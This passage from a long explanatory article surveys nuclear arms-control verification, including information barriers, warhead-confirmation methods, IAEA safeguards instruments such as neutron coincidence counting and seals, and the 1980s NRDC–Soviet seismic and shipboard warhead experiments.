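The hardest part is getting the first template. If the host supplies a fake as the trusted example, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could choose the example at random from warheads on deployed missiles, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence. Tewell also suggests checking the example with the attribute method first. Someone then has to store the template for years. Inspectors cannot take it home because it contains secret data, and the host must have no chance to replace it.

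| | Attribute method | Template method |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors compare the object with | Agreed thresholds | A trusted example |
| Can it identify the type of warhead? | No | Yes |
| Secret data in storage | None | The template |
| Likely way to cheat | Present other material that meets the thresholds | Supply a fake as the trusted example |
| Works best for | A mixture of objects with similar features | Many objects of the same type |

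Specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, but most American and Russian work shifted to attributes in the 1990s, partly because the two governments could not resolve their concerns about storing and sharing templates.

### The information barrier

Both methods collect secret data, so both need an information barrier, which is hardware and software that take a secret measurement and show only an agreed answer. Usually the answer is a green or red light. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) describe a detailed design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The team came from Los Alamos, Livermore, the IAEA and two Russian institutes, including the weapons laboratory at Sarov. Its design had these main features:

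- Metal shielding around the detectors, cables and computers keeps radio signals from getting in or out.
- The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data is in memory that goes blank when the power goes off.
- The operator can only press a few simple switches.
- Data barriers allow signals to travel in one direction only.
- A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone opens a door during a secret measurement.

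These features protect the host, but the inspector also needs assurance that no hidden function turns the light green for a fake. The designers therefore gave the system an open mode for unclassified plutonium, in which the inspector can see the full spectrum and all the calculations. In secure mode, the inspector sees only the lights. The computer that analyzes the measurement receives no signal about which mode is on, so a hidden program could not use the switch to produce false results only in secure mode.

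A program could still recognize the test object. The best way to rule this out would be to test the equipment on a warhead with known properties, but the host cannot reveal those properties to an inspector. So the test sources have to be unclassified, and they may look quite different from real warheads.

Secrecy also made the equipment hard to repair. American engineers built two prototypes, which they showed to Russian and other specialists in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers spent much of their time looking for the causes, because secure mode hid the diagnostic information as well as the measurements. They later considered a separate display of error codes that only the host could read.

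### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to develop a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Both countries wanted to be able to submit the material while it was still in secret shapes. The project lasted until 2002. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an IAEA conference abstract, counts 98 joint events.

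The parties had to decide how much to prove. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes four options. The IAEA could accept only unclassified material, accept material in secret shapes without showing that it came from warheads, confirm that each object was a warhead or a particular component, or start monitoring when warheads left their missiles. The parties chose the second option. Confirming warheads would have raised much greater security concerns and required templates the IAEA could trust. The inspectors would therefore have learned that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass, but not whether it had ever been in a warhead.

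The most convincing American demonstration took place at Los Alamos on August 16, 2000, outside the formal initiative but with many of the same people. Los Alamos, Livermore and another government laboratory had built a system that checked six attributes. The thresholds were based on facts that both governments could discuss openly:

| Attribute | What the system checked |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | The spectrum contains plutonium's characteristic gamma rays |
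| Isotopic ratio | There is less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | There are more than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | The plutonium dates from before January 1, 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | The plutonium is metal and not a chemical compound |
| Symmetry | None of the eight groups of neutron detectors differs from the average by more than 15 percent |

The operators first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, so that the Russian delegation could see the system working. They then switched to secure mode and measured a real weapon pit. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the lights confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing secret information. The Russians then chose one of the unclassified samples, and the operators measured it again, this time in secure mode, with consistent results.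 The operators also showed that the system shut down when someone tried to get past the barrier.

The demonstration was strong evidence that a barrier could protect a real weapon component, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined cheat, because the country that owned the pit had also built the equipment. The Russian visitors could examine the hardware afterward and question the engineers, but a treaty inspector would want to take a copy apart.

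By November 2001, Washington and Moscow were close to a model verification agreement. Shea blames the new Bush and Putin administrations for halting the work. The two governments closed the initiative in 2002 and declared it a success. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying such material. Mayhew and colleagues also cite a loss of political momentum, but add that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or how to define irreversible disarmament. Their co-author Laura Rockwood took part in the initiative as an IAEA lawyer.

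The working group's conclusion was probably fair for the task it had chosen, which was checking plutonium, not confirming warheads. But Russia then decided to store only plutonium in unclassified shapes at Mayak, the new facility where the system would have been used, so there was no longer an immediate need for an information barrier.

### The system built at Sarov

Russian scientists at the Sarov laboratory, formerly Arzamas-16, finished their own version anyway, the Attribute Verification System with Neutron and Gamma measurement (AVNG). Los Alamos and Livermore supported the work under a contract between the laboratories. The AVNG checked the initiative's three attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms.

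The laboratory demonstrated the system over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that Russia had made four certified plutonium sources for the tests. The operators measured three of them, and each should have produced a different pattern of lights:

| Source | Contains plutonium? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
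| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

They also measured an imitation made of californium and europium, which emits neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays but contains no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. Kondratov and colleagues don't describe measuring the fourth source, which would have been the hardest to classify because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the two thresholds.

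All the sources were unclassified. To test secure mode, the operators filled in the groove that marked one container as safe to measure openly. On the last day they opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the computers shut down in a controlled way and the system switched itself off.

The American observers followed the work from a conference room in an unrestricted area, by telephone in the mornings and by watching a continuous video recording in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the operators an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera". Once they chose which source the operators should measure next, and once they asked for a calibration with an empty container, which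 failed as it should.

In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues say they think the Americans' long involvement in the design also mattered. The Americans had reviewed the plans at many joint meetings and recognized every component. The electronics consisted of simple commercial modules, each with one clear function. Thron and colleagues do not claim that this is proof. They think confidence in such a system comes from many layers of checks. The evidence supports that modest claim, but the project took more than a decade and depended on a period of unusually good relations between the laboratories.

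### Britain, Norway and China

Britain and Norway worked together on warhead dismantlement from 2007 to 2015. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let Norway learn anything about real ones. The two countries designed an information barrier around a germanium detector. The system checked for plutonium, compared the isotopes with a threshold, and showed the result with a red or green light.

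The partners avoided the secrecy problem in their trials by not using any plutonium. They built a mock bomb called Odin that contained radioactive cobalt and sodium instead. In June 2009 they rehearsed an inspection in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain supplying the inspectors. The exercise, described in UK-Norway Initiative (2010), concentrated on managed access, the procedures for letting inspectors into a sensitive building without exposing its secrets. The trials gave both sides useful practice but provided little evidence of how the detector would perform on a warhead.

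In 2011, a Chinese institute finished a system much like the one shown at Los Alamos. It also measured six attributes of plutonium. The institute belongs to the organization that designs China's nuclear weapons, and Jie Yan, who wrote the review with Alexander Glaser of Princeton, worked there. Laboratories in several nuclear-armed states have therefore built information barriers, but Yan and Glaser found no common standard for them.

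### The zero-knowledge method

An information barrier hides secret data after a detector has collected it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that never collects the secret data. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method compares an object with a trusted warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors on the other side. Ordinarily, the counts would form an image, with fewer neutrons wherever the object is thicker or denser. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with the number of counts needed to bring the expected count up to a fixed total.

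Suppose the fixed value is 5,000. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through 2,000 neutrons on average, so the host preloads that detector with about 3,000 counts. At another position it lets through 1,000, and the host preloads about 4,000. If the object is genuine, every detector reads about 5,000 and the image is blank.

Neutron counts vary randomly, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000, the spread is about 71. If the host has replaced some of the material and 500 more neutrons get through at one position, the detector there reads about 5,500. That difference is seven times the typical spread and would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion measurements.

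A smaller change is harder to detect. An extra 100 neutrons is only 1.4 times the spread, and a difference that large often occurs by chance. If the beam runs four times as long and the preloads are four times as large, the difference grows to 400 neutrons while the spread only doubles, to 141, so the difference becomes 2.8 times the spread.

The preloads must also vary randomly. If the host always loaded exactly 3,000 counts at the first position, only the 2,000 neutrons from the beam would vary, and the spread would be 45 instead of 71. An inspector could then calculate the secret count from the spread. If the host draws each preload at random from the right distribution, the spread is 71 at every position, and the inspector can't use it to infer the count.

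The host could still try to cheat by preloading some detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use with the trusted warhead and which to use with the object under test. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits a fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of getting the fake through. The chance of getting it through five rounds, each with new detectors and a new random choice, is about 3 percent.

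The Princeton group planned to use bubble detectors, tubes of gel in which neutrons create small visible bubbles. Inspectors can count the bubbles without any electronics, so there is no circuit that could hide a function. But the method needs a trusted warhead to compare others against, and it protects secrets only when the objects match. If an honest host placed a warhead slightly out of position, differences would show up around the edges of its parts and reveal something about their shape.

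The first results came from computer calculations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues reported a working version in *Nature Communications* that could check whether two metal test objects matched without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment confirmed the principle, but these objects are much simpler than a warhead, which emits its own radiation and sits inside a container.

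Other groups have since tried different designs, including one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one from Sandia called CONFIDANTE (Hamel, 2018, *Next-Generation Arms-Control Agreements Based on Emerging Radiation Detection Technologies*). Sandia's system directly compares the neutrons from two objects as part of the detector rotates. If the objects match, the neutron count stays level apart from random variation. Sandia had demonstrated the concept by 2018.

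Mayhew and colleagues call the zero-knowledge approach promising because it addresses both the host's and the inspector's concerns at once. They also warn that such systems are complex and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to negotiate their use.

### Why no treaty has used these systems

As of April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues considered some of the systems for confirming warheads fairly mature, but no treaty had used one. The simplest reason is that no treaty has needed one, because past agreements counted missiles and bombers instead. The Trilateral Initiative ended before any agreement used its equipment, and New START, the most obvious basis for a treaty on warheads, has expired.

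Technical problems would remain even if governments wanted such a treaty. Polack and colleagues, who work at Sandia, report that trust is hard to establish in any system with a lot of software, especially if a manufacturer will not disclose its code. Commercial radiation detectors have also become harder to trust over the past two decades because many now have wireless connections and smartphone interfaces, which no host would allow near a warhead.

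Another difficulty is that engineers need years to develop a trusted instrument, but they cannot know which measurements a treaty will allow until negotiations are well under way. Sandia's answer is to build instruments from simple modules that each do one job and pass data in one direction. Two countries could supply alternating modules, so that each would control what goes into and comes out of the other's. In 2020 this was still a design, and prototypes were planned.

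Much of the recent work avoids measuring warheads. In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Swiss armed forces held a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen to confirm that nuclear weapons were absent. Confirming absence is easier than confirming a warhead because, if the declaration is true, there are no design secrets to protect. *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) reports that the equipment recorded no spectra and stored no data.

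The James Martin Center has proposed a "warhead passport", which would track declared warheads between storage, maintenance and deployment. Inspectors would use sensors and seals to check that none had left the system, but would not measure the warheads themselves. Supporters hope that nuclear-armed states will therefore accept it more readily as a starting point. The passport would not catch a host that declared dummies at the outset, although the host would have to keep its declarations consistent with everything other countries already knew about its arsenal.

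*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to strengthen these declarations. The host would give the other side a hash of each declaration, a short code that changes if anyone alters the declaration. If the host later revealed the declaration, the other side could recalculate the hash to confirm that nothing had changed. The proposal combines American and Russian hash methods so that neither country has to rely entirely on the other's. The hash can't show whether the declaration was true in the first place.

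Livermore still works on direct measurements. LLNL's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* shows a commercial germanium detector that checks whether nuclear material is weapons grade and has a mass above 500 grams, the same threshold the Russian delegation saw in 2000. In 2024 the UN General Assembly began a process to set up an expert group on disarmament verification. Mayhew and colleagues expect the group to start work in 2027.

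## How did the laboratories equip nuclear inspectors?

No treaty has used the systems for confirming warheads, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have used similar instruments for decades. Most of the material they check is civilian, so they can usually see the full measurement and don't need an information barrier. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reports that in 2009 inspectors carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities and used 964 measuring systems and 1,133 video cameras. Many of the measuring systems began as Los Alamos designs.

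### What an inspector has to establish

A state under safeguards declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is. Inspectors have to establish that the declared material is present and that the state has not diverted any of it to weapons. Since 1997, many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more authority to look for material and activities that a state has not declared.

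The basic method is accounting. For each plant and period, inspectors check this sum:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + receipts − removals − final inventory

The answer should be zero, but it rarely is because of measurement errors. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the combined error is 1 percent, an honest operator could easily come up 10 kilograms short.

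The agency judges such a shortfall against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA uses these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from other unirradiated forms, 1 to 3 months from spent fuel |
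| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The figure for plutonium is twice the 4 kilograms that the United States has said is hypothetically enough for one device, partly because it allows for manufacturing losses. The conversion times help determine how often inspectors visit. A state could turn diverted plutonium metal into weapon parts within about a week, so a yearly check would come far too late.

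A state can divert nuclear material abruptly or in many small removals over a year. It might hide the diversion by overstating what a plant shipped out, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors count items to find any that are missing, then use radiation measurements, accurate to a few percent, to find items that have lost some of their material. Small removals over a long period are harder to detect, so inspectors send samples to laboratories for chemical analysis, which is typically accurate to better than 1 percent.

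### The program at Los Alamos

In the early 1960s, inspectors had to rely heavily on chemical analysis. This was slow and used up the sample, so nobody could measure it again if the plant's operator disputed the result. Robert Keepin, a nuclear physicist at Los Alamos, spent two years at the agency's headquarters in Vienna and returned in late 1965 convinced that his laboratory should develop something faster. He recalled that it took a long series of briefings, hearings and "button-holing" to persuade the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee to fund the country's first safeguards research program.

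The program started in December 1966 with about 15 scientists. Their aim was nondestructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without damaging it and often without opening its container. Howard Menlove joined in 1967 and was still working at Los Alamos 55 years later. He told Bartman for *Waging nuclear peace* (2022) that the team had expected to exhaust the field within five years.

The scientists used physics that the laboratory already needed for weapons and reactors: how often nuclei split, how many neutrons they release, and how those neutrons travel through other materials. Los Alamos also had plutonium in many forms, and some of its staff had trouble keeping track of it. In 1967 the safeguards team and the plutonium facility's staff formed a committee to find uses for the new methods. One of the facility staff's first requests was for a way to measure scrap and waste, because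 a small sample from a drum of mixed waste may not represent the rest.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said in 1969 that the laboratory's pioneering weapons work had left it with a "profound concern" that nobody should use such weapons by surprise or after a theft. The safeguards program also suited the laboratory's interests because, unlike test bans, it restricted other countries' access to weapons and not Los Alamos's own work. To make the arrangement look fairer, the United States and Britain volunteered to put their civilian facilities under safeguards, but not their weapons plants.

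After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, the number of power reactors under safeguards rose from 10 in 1970 to 126 at the end of 1980. In 1971 Los Alamos gave the agency its first portable instrument for nondestructive assay, a battery-powered gamma-ray detector about the size of a briefcase.

### Neutron coincidence counting

Some of the neutrons from a plutonium sample come from nuclei that split on their own. Alpha particles from the plutonium can also knock neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen and fluorine. The number of these extra neutrons depends on the material's chemical form and impurities, so a simple neutron count is a poor guide to the mass of plutonium.

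A coincidence counter separates the two kinds of neutron by timing. Alpha particles knock out neutrons one at a time, but about 70 percent of plutonium-240 fissions release two or more at once. Ensslin, Harker and colleagues (1998), in *Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting*, describe the method in detail. With the settings the agency uses, a measurement works like this:

1. The inspector puts a can of plutonium into a well lined with polyethylene, which contains tubes of helium-3 gas.
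2. Neutrons from the can slow down as they hit hydrogen nuclei in the polyethylene. A typical fission neutron needs about 27 collisions.
3. A helium-3 nucleus captures a slow neutron and breaks into two charged fragments, which produce an electrical pulse in the tube.
4. The electronics look for other pulses within about 64 millionths of a second of each pulse. They count every pair, whether the two neutrons came from the same fission or arrived together by chance.
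5. The electronics repeat the count with a delay of about 1,000 millionths of a second. Any other neutrons from the same fission have disappeared by then, so this count contains only chance pairs.
6. Software subtracts the second count from the first. The remainder is the number of true pairs, which a calibration curve converts into a mass.

Ensslin and colleagues compare the electronics to an escalator that each pulse rides for a fixed time. Whenever a new pulse arrives, the circuit adds the number of pulses already on the escalator to its total. If four neutrons arrive close together, it adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 to get 6, which is the number of possible pairs among four neutrons.

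The rate of chance pairs is

A = G × S²

where S is the number of neutrons counted per second and G is the length of the counting window in seconds. With a window of 64 millionths of a second, 1,000 neutrons a second produce 64 chance pairs a second, and 10,000 neutrons produce 6,400. Strong sources of single neutrons can therefore bury the true pairs in chance ones.

The true pairs come almost entirely from three isotopes, plutonium-238, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. Physicists combine them into an effective mass, the amount of plutonium-240 that would produce the same number of pairs:

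effective mass = 2.52 m(238) + m(240) + 1.68 m(242)

The multipliers reflect how often each isotope splits and how many neutrons it releases. Suppose a can holds one kilogram of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, with this mix:

| Isotope | Mass | Multiplier | Contribution to effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 10 g | 2.52 | 25.2 g |
| Plutonium-239 | 600 g | 0 | 0 |
| Plutonium-240 | 240 g | 1 | 240 g |
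| Plutonium-241 | 100 g | 0 | 0 |
| Plutonium-242 | 50 g | 1.68 | 84 g |
| Total | 1,000 g | | 349.2 g |

An inspector works in the other direction. The counter gives an effective mass of 349.2 grams, and a gamma-ray measurement gives the share of each isotope. The total mass is then

349.2 / (2.52 × 0.01 + 0.24 + 1.68 × 0.05) = 349.2 / 0.3492 = 1,000 grams

The gamma-ray measurement also guards against a state taking weapons plutonium and leaving reactor plutonium in its place. If the effective mass of weapons plutonium is only 6 percent of its total mass, then 5.8 kilograms of it would produce about as many neutron pairs as the kilogram of reactor plutonium in the example. Counting pairs might therefore miss the swap, but the isotopes and the weight would reveal it.

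For pure plutonium, the agency's standard counter is accurate to about 1 percent. Impure material is harder to measure because there are three unknowns: the effective mass, the number of neutrons from alpha particles, and the number of extra fissions that neutrons trigger inside the sample. A coincidence counter supplies only two numbers, the total count and the pairs. Los Alamos therefore developed multiplicity counters, which also count groups of three. The chance of detecting all three neutrons is proportional to the cube of the counter's efficiency, so raising the efficiency from 18 to 55 percent increases the count of triples about 29-fold. A Los Alamos counter with about 80 helium tubes reaches the higher efficiency, but a measurement usually takes 15 to 30 minutes instead of a few. When the agency used it on plutonium scrap standards, the results differed from the operators' figures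 by 0.6 percent on average.

Uranium-235 rarely splits on its own, so inspectors use a counter with small built-in neutron sources to make it split, and count the pairs of neutrons in the same way.

### Measuring enrichment with gamma rays

Inspectors also need to know how enriched a uranium sample is. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts. Uranium absorbs these rays so well that only those from the outer layer reach a detector. Once the metal is more than about 3 millimeters thick, making it thicker does not change the reading. The count rate then depends only on the enrichment, as long as the detector stays in the same position. If a 3 percent sample gives 300 counts a second, an unknown sample that gives 400 is 4 percent enriched.

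Enrichment plants ship uranium in steel cylinders whose walls absorb some of the rays, so the inspector measures the wall's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge and corrects for it. At some plants, permanent detectors on the pipes check that the gas inside is not highly enriched and send the agency a status message twice a day.

### Seals, cameras and portals

Inspectors use seals to avoid measuring everything on every visit, which would be slow and expensive. They seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they can usually rely on the earlier measurement. Each seal has a unique identity so that nobody can replace it with a copy. Sandia's Cobra seal is a loop of plastic optical fibers. As the inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the fibers at random, so light shining through the loop makes a pattern that is very hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph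 the pattern and check the seal against the photograph on later visits. In 2009 the agency removed and checked 19,662 seals of all kinds and checked another 8,532 in place.

The agency uses cameras to monitor places such as spent fuel ponds, where heavy equipment seldom moves. It sets the interval between pictures so that a camera photographs any removal at least twice, which shows the direction of movement. If removing a fuel container takes at least 20 minutes, one picture every 10 minutes is enough. The agency's cameras first used film and then videotape, and Sandia built one of the videotape systems. Later cameras record digital images and authenticate them so that nobody can substitute old pictures. Where material would be hard to measure again, the agency often uses two devices that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as a camera and a seal.

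A portal monitor checks everything that leaves a site. Sandia designed the best-known one for the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. American inspectors had to make sure that no banned SS-20s left the factory among the permitted SS-25s, which were very similar in size. Light beams across the exit measured the outline of each vehicle. Any vehicle too small to hold a banned missile could leave without further checks. Inspectors examined larger ones with an X-ray system called CargoScan and a machine that measured missile stages.

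Sandia's engineers had started on the concept before negotiators asked for it. DeLand recalls great skepticism that anyone would ever use it. When negotiators did need it, the team had six months to show that it worked. Sandia built a full test site at an Air Force base in Albuquerque. The system at Votkinsk ran from 1988 until 2010. Without the early work, negotiators would probably have had to settle for a less reliable check.

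### Securing Russian material

The laboratories' work in Russia in the 1990s dealt mainly with protecting nuclear material from thieves, including a plant's own employees. This is the purpose of national safeguards, whereas international safeguards are meant to catch a government that diverts its own material. A national system has to react much faster. Keepin gives the example of a threat to scatter 100 grams of plutonium, a small fraction of the agency's significant quantity, and says that a national system should notice such losses within minutes or hours.

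The American laboratories had built systems to protect and track nuclear material at their own plants, with fences, alarms, radiation detectors at exits, frequent inventories, and a rule that nobody could handle sensitive material alone. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, American officials feared that weapons material might disappear from Russian sites. The laboratories could respond quickly partly because their scientists had met their Russian counterparts during the Joint Verification Experiment. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited Sarov in February 1992, and a program to secure and account for Russian material followed. In 1994, the two governments signed an agreement that let specialists share sensitive but unclassified work on warhead safety, tamper-indicating devices and the monitoring of dismantlement.

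In a related program that ended in 2013, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons program and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. At 90 percent enrichment, that is about 18,000 significant quantities. Livermore helped monitor the process, according to the National Academies.

Some of the joint work also produced tested equipment. At a site in St. Petersburg, Russian military specialists tested an automatic inventory system for stored warheads in April 2005 and a version for road and rail transport in June 2007. Pregenzer and Dreicer report that a test of the complete system was due in March 2009, but the project ended in December 2008. The warhead safety agreement had already expired in 2005. Russia stopped most of the remaining cooperation on material security at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. The Russian sites kept their new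 fences and detectors, but American specialists could no longer visit to check whether anyone was maintaining them.

### From prototype to routine use

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no weapons program to supply it with instruments or experienced staff. Member states' support programs develop equipment to meet needs that the agency defines. A national laboratory typically builds a prototype, the agency tests it, and a company manufactures it. Mirion, for instance, sells the *JCC-31 High Level Neutron Coincidence Counter*, which uses technology from Los Alamos.

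The United States funded some of this equipment to meet its own needs. The Department of Energy funded most of the work on multiplicity counters because it wanted to account more accurately for the impure plutonium in its plants. By 1998, agency inspectors were beginning to use the counters to check surplus American weapons material.

Many prototypes never reach routine use. Starting in 2008, a Los Alamos project considered 14 ways to measure spent fuel and developed five. Two of the resulting instruments, each the size of a commercial refrigerator, worked well in tests in Sweden, but inspectors were using neither in 2022.

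Menlove says most of his 20 or 30 systems now in use began with a visit to a plant and a conversation about its problems. Los Alamos also sends experts to work in Vienna for several years at a time, and they return with a better idea of what inspectors need.

Inspectors have trained in nondestructive assay at Los Alamos since 1980. Recruits train in Vienna for four to six months, then take an intensive two-week course at the laboratory, where they can practice on real nuclear material. Sandia has also trained inspectors for decades. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos marks 60 years of safeguards at anniversary symposium* (2026), about 7,000 people have trained at Los Alamos, including staff of national regulators and nuclear plants. Peter Santi, who works on safeguards there, thinks a revival of nuclear power could require training that many people every decade.

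### How far the agency depends on the laboratories

Bartman reports in the laboratory's own magazine that Los Alamos developed most of the agency's more than 100 nondestructive assay systems. The claim is plausible, since the agency's handbook includes many counters that Los Alamos designed. Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, who trained at Los Alamos in the 1980s, said at the anniversary symposium, "We need Los Alamos' support to follow through on our mandate." The agency depends less on Los Alamos for cameras, and some of its camera systems came from Euratom, the European nuclear agency.

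Before inspectors can use a new device routinely, the agency evaluates its accuracy, its reliability, and how well it works when inspectors use it at real plants. It then has to authorize the equipment and its software. These tests can show that a counter works, but they may not reveal a hidden function. The designers of treaty sensors also worried about this problem.

But a hidden bias would be hard to sustain in ordinary safeguards. Inspectors can test a counter on plutonium of known mass, look at the full results, and send samples for chemical analysis. To make an innocent country look guilty, an American laboratory would have to corrupt several unrelated measurements in the same direction. Countries under inspection may worry more about where their data goes, and the agency can encrypt its transmissions to keep outsiders from reading them.

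The agency's need for money, expertise and access to plutonium is harder to reduce. If American support ended, inspectors could keep using their existing counters and buy more from companies. But the agency would struggle to replace the training at Los Alamos, and new types of reactor and fuel will need instruments that nobody has built yet.

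## Could verification have been built without the weapons laboratories?

Governments gave the weapons laboratories money, secret data and nuclear material that almost nobody else could get, so the laboratories' record is weak evidence of whether other institutions could have built the same equipment. Several projects from the 1970s and 1980s are better evidence because people outside the weapons laboratories led them.

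### A private seismic network in Kazakhstan

On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had the idea. His Soviet partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy who advised Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

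NRDC had no experience in seismology. It raised money from foundations and recruited seismologists from universities in California, Nevada and Colorado. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, about a tenth of what the Kearsarge nuclear test cost two years later.

The Americans set up their first station on July 9, six weeks after the signing. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the permanent stations that followed. Each stood on granite, with a seismometer in a borehole 70 to 100 meters deep. The stations were 200 to 300 kilometers from the test site, which the Americans could not enter.

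The project was private only on the American side. A Communist Party resolution also dated July 9, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), put Velikhov in charge and ordered coverage in Pravda and on television. The resolution accepted a memo from six senior officials, including Yefim Slavsky, whose ministry ran the weapons laboratories. The Soviet seismologists came from the academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth, which also did scientific work for the Defense Ministry's test-monitoring service. Amramina and Pilipenko report in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018) that Slavsky's ministry and the Defense Ministry both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, so Slavsky may have signed the memo under political pressure.

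The Reagan administration was less cooperative. When Soviet seismologists came to choose sites in November 1986, the State Department would not let them enter Nevada. According to NRDC, the administration wanted them to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX first. The seismologists chose the sites from documents instead. The House had voted that August to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and NRDC gave its project some of the credit. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

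In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons in Kazakhstan. Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (1989) says they wanted to test the seismic stations' sensitivity and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes. Three members of Congress and several reporters came to watch. About two minutes before one explosion, the recorder began to move, and many of those present thought the charge had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego quickly recognized the signal as a distant earthquake. The explosion happened on schedule, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

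According to the Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*, the partners opened the Nevada stations in early 1988 and fired three ten-ton charges that April, one of them under the Black Rock Desert. Soviet scientists brought a digital recorder they had upgraded for the project, because their older equipment was less advanced than the American instruments. The upgraded device later recorded one of the two nuclear explosions of the Joint Verification Experiment.

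Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that three such stations could reliably detect explosions of about 0.01 kilotons packed into rock and locate them to within 3 to 5 kilometers. With the muffling that the Sterling test demonstrated, an explosion of up to about 0.7 kilotons in a cavity could produce an equally small signal. The project also found that waves from Semipalatinsk should be more than twice as large as waves from an equal explosion in Nevada, a difference of more than 0.3 magnitude units, compared with the correction of 0.2 that the US government adopted in 1977.

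Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of this. The main achievement was demonstrating it in public. The stations would also have needed more protection under a treaty, because Soviet staff operated them around the clock and the partners planned to send the data from two of them through a computer center in Moscow. An inspector would have wanted something like the signed data and tamper protection that Sandia had developed.

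The US government later took over much of the work. *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), written for the Senate, explains that the partners began moving the stations to new sites in 1988 and that Congress then paid for the American share through the Pentagon's research agency. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty named three Soviet stations for American yield measurements. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, had started under NRDC's agreement with the academy.

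### The warhead on the Slava

Nuclear cruise missiles on ships were a major obstacle in the START negotiations. The Soviet government wanted to limit them, but the US government argued that nobody could verify a limit. The US Navy refuses to say which of its ships carry nuclear weapons, and it did not want Soviet inspectors on board. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to hold joint experiments. Cochran (1989) complained that Washington had done nothing about the agreement and had opposed the experiment that NRDC and the academy organized themselves.

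On July 5, 1989, scientists tried seven detectors on the Slava, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had left one nuclear-armed missile on board. The five-member American team included Cochran and Steve Fetter, a University of Maryland physicist who had spent a year at Livermore. The team brought a commercial germanium detector and placed it on the launch tube, about 70 centimeters from the center of the warhead.

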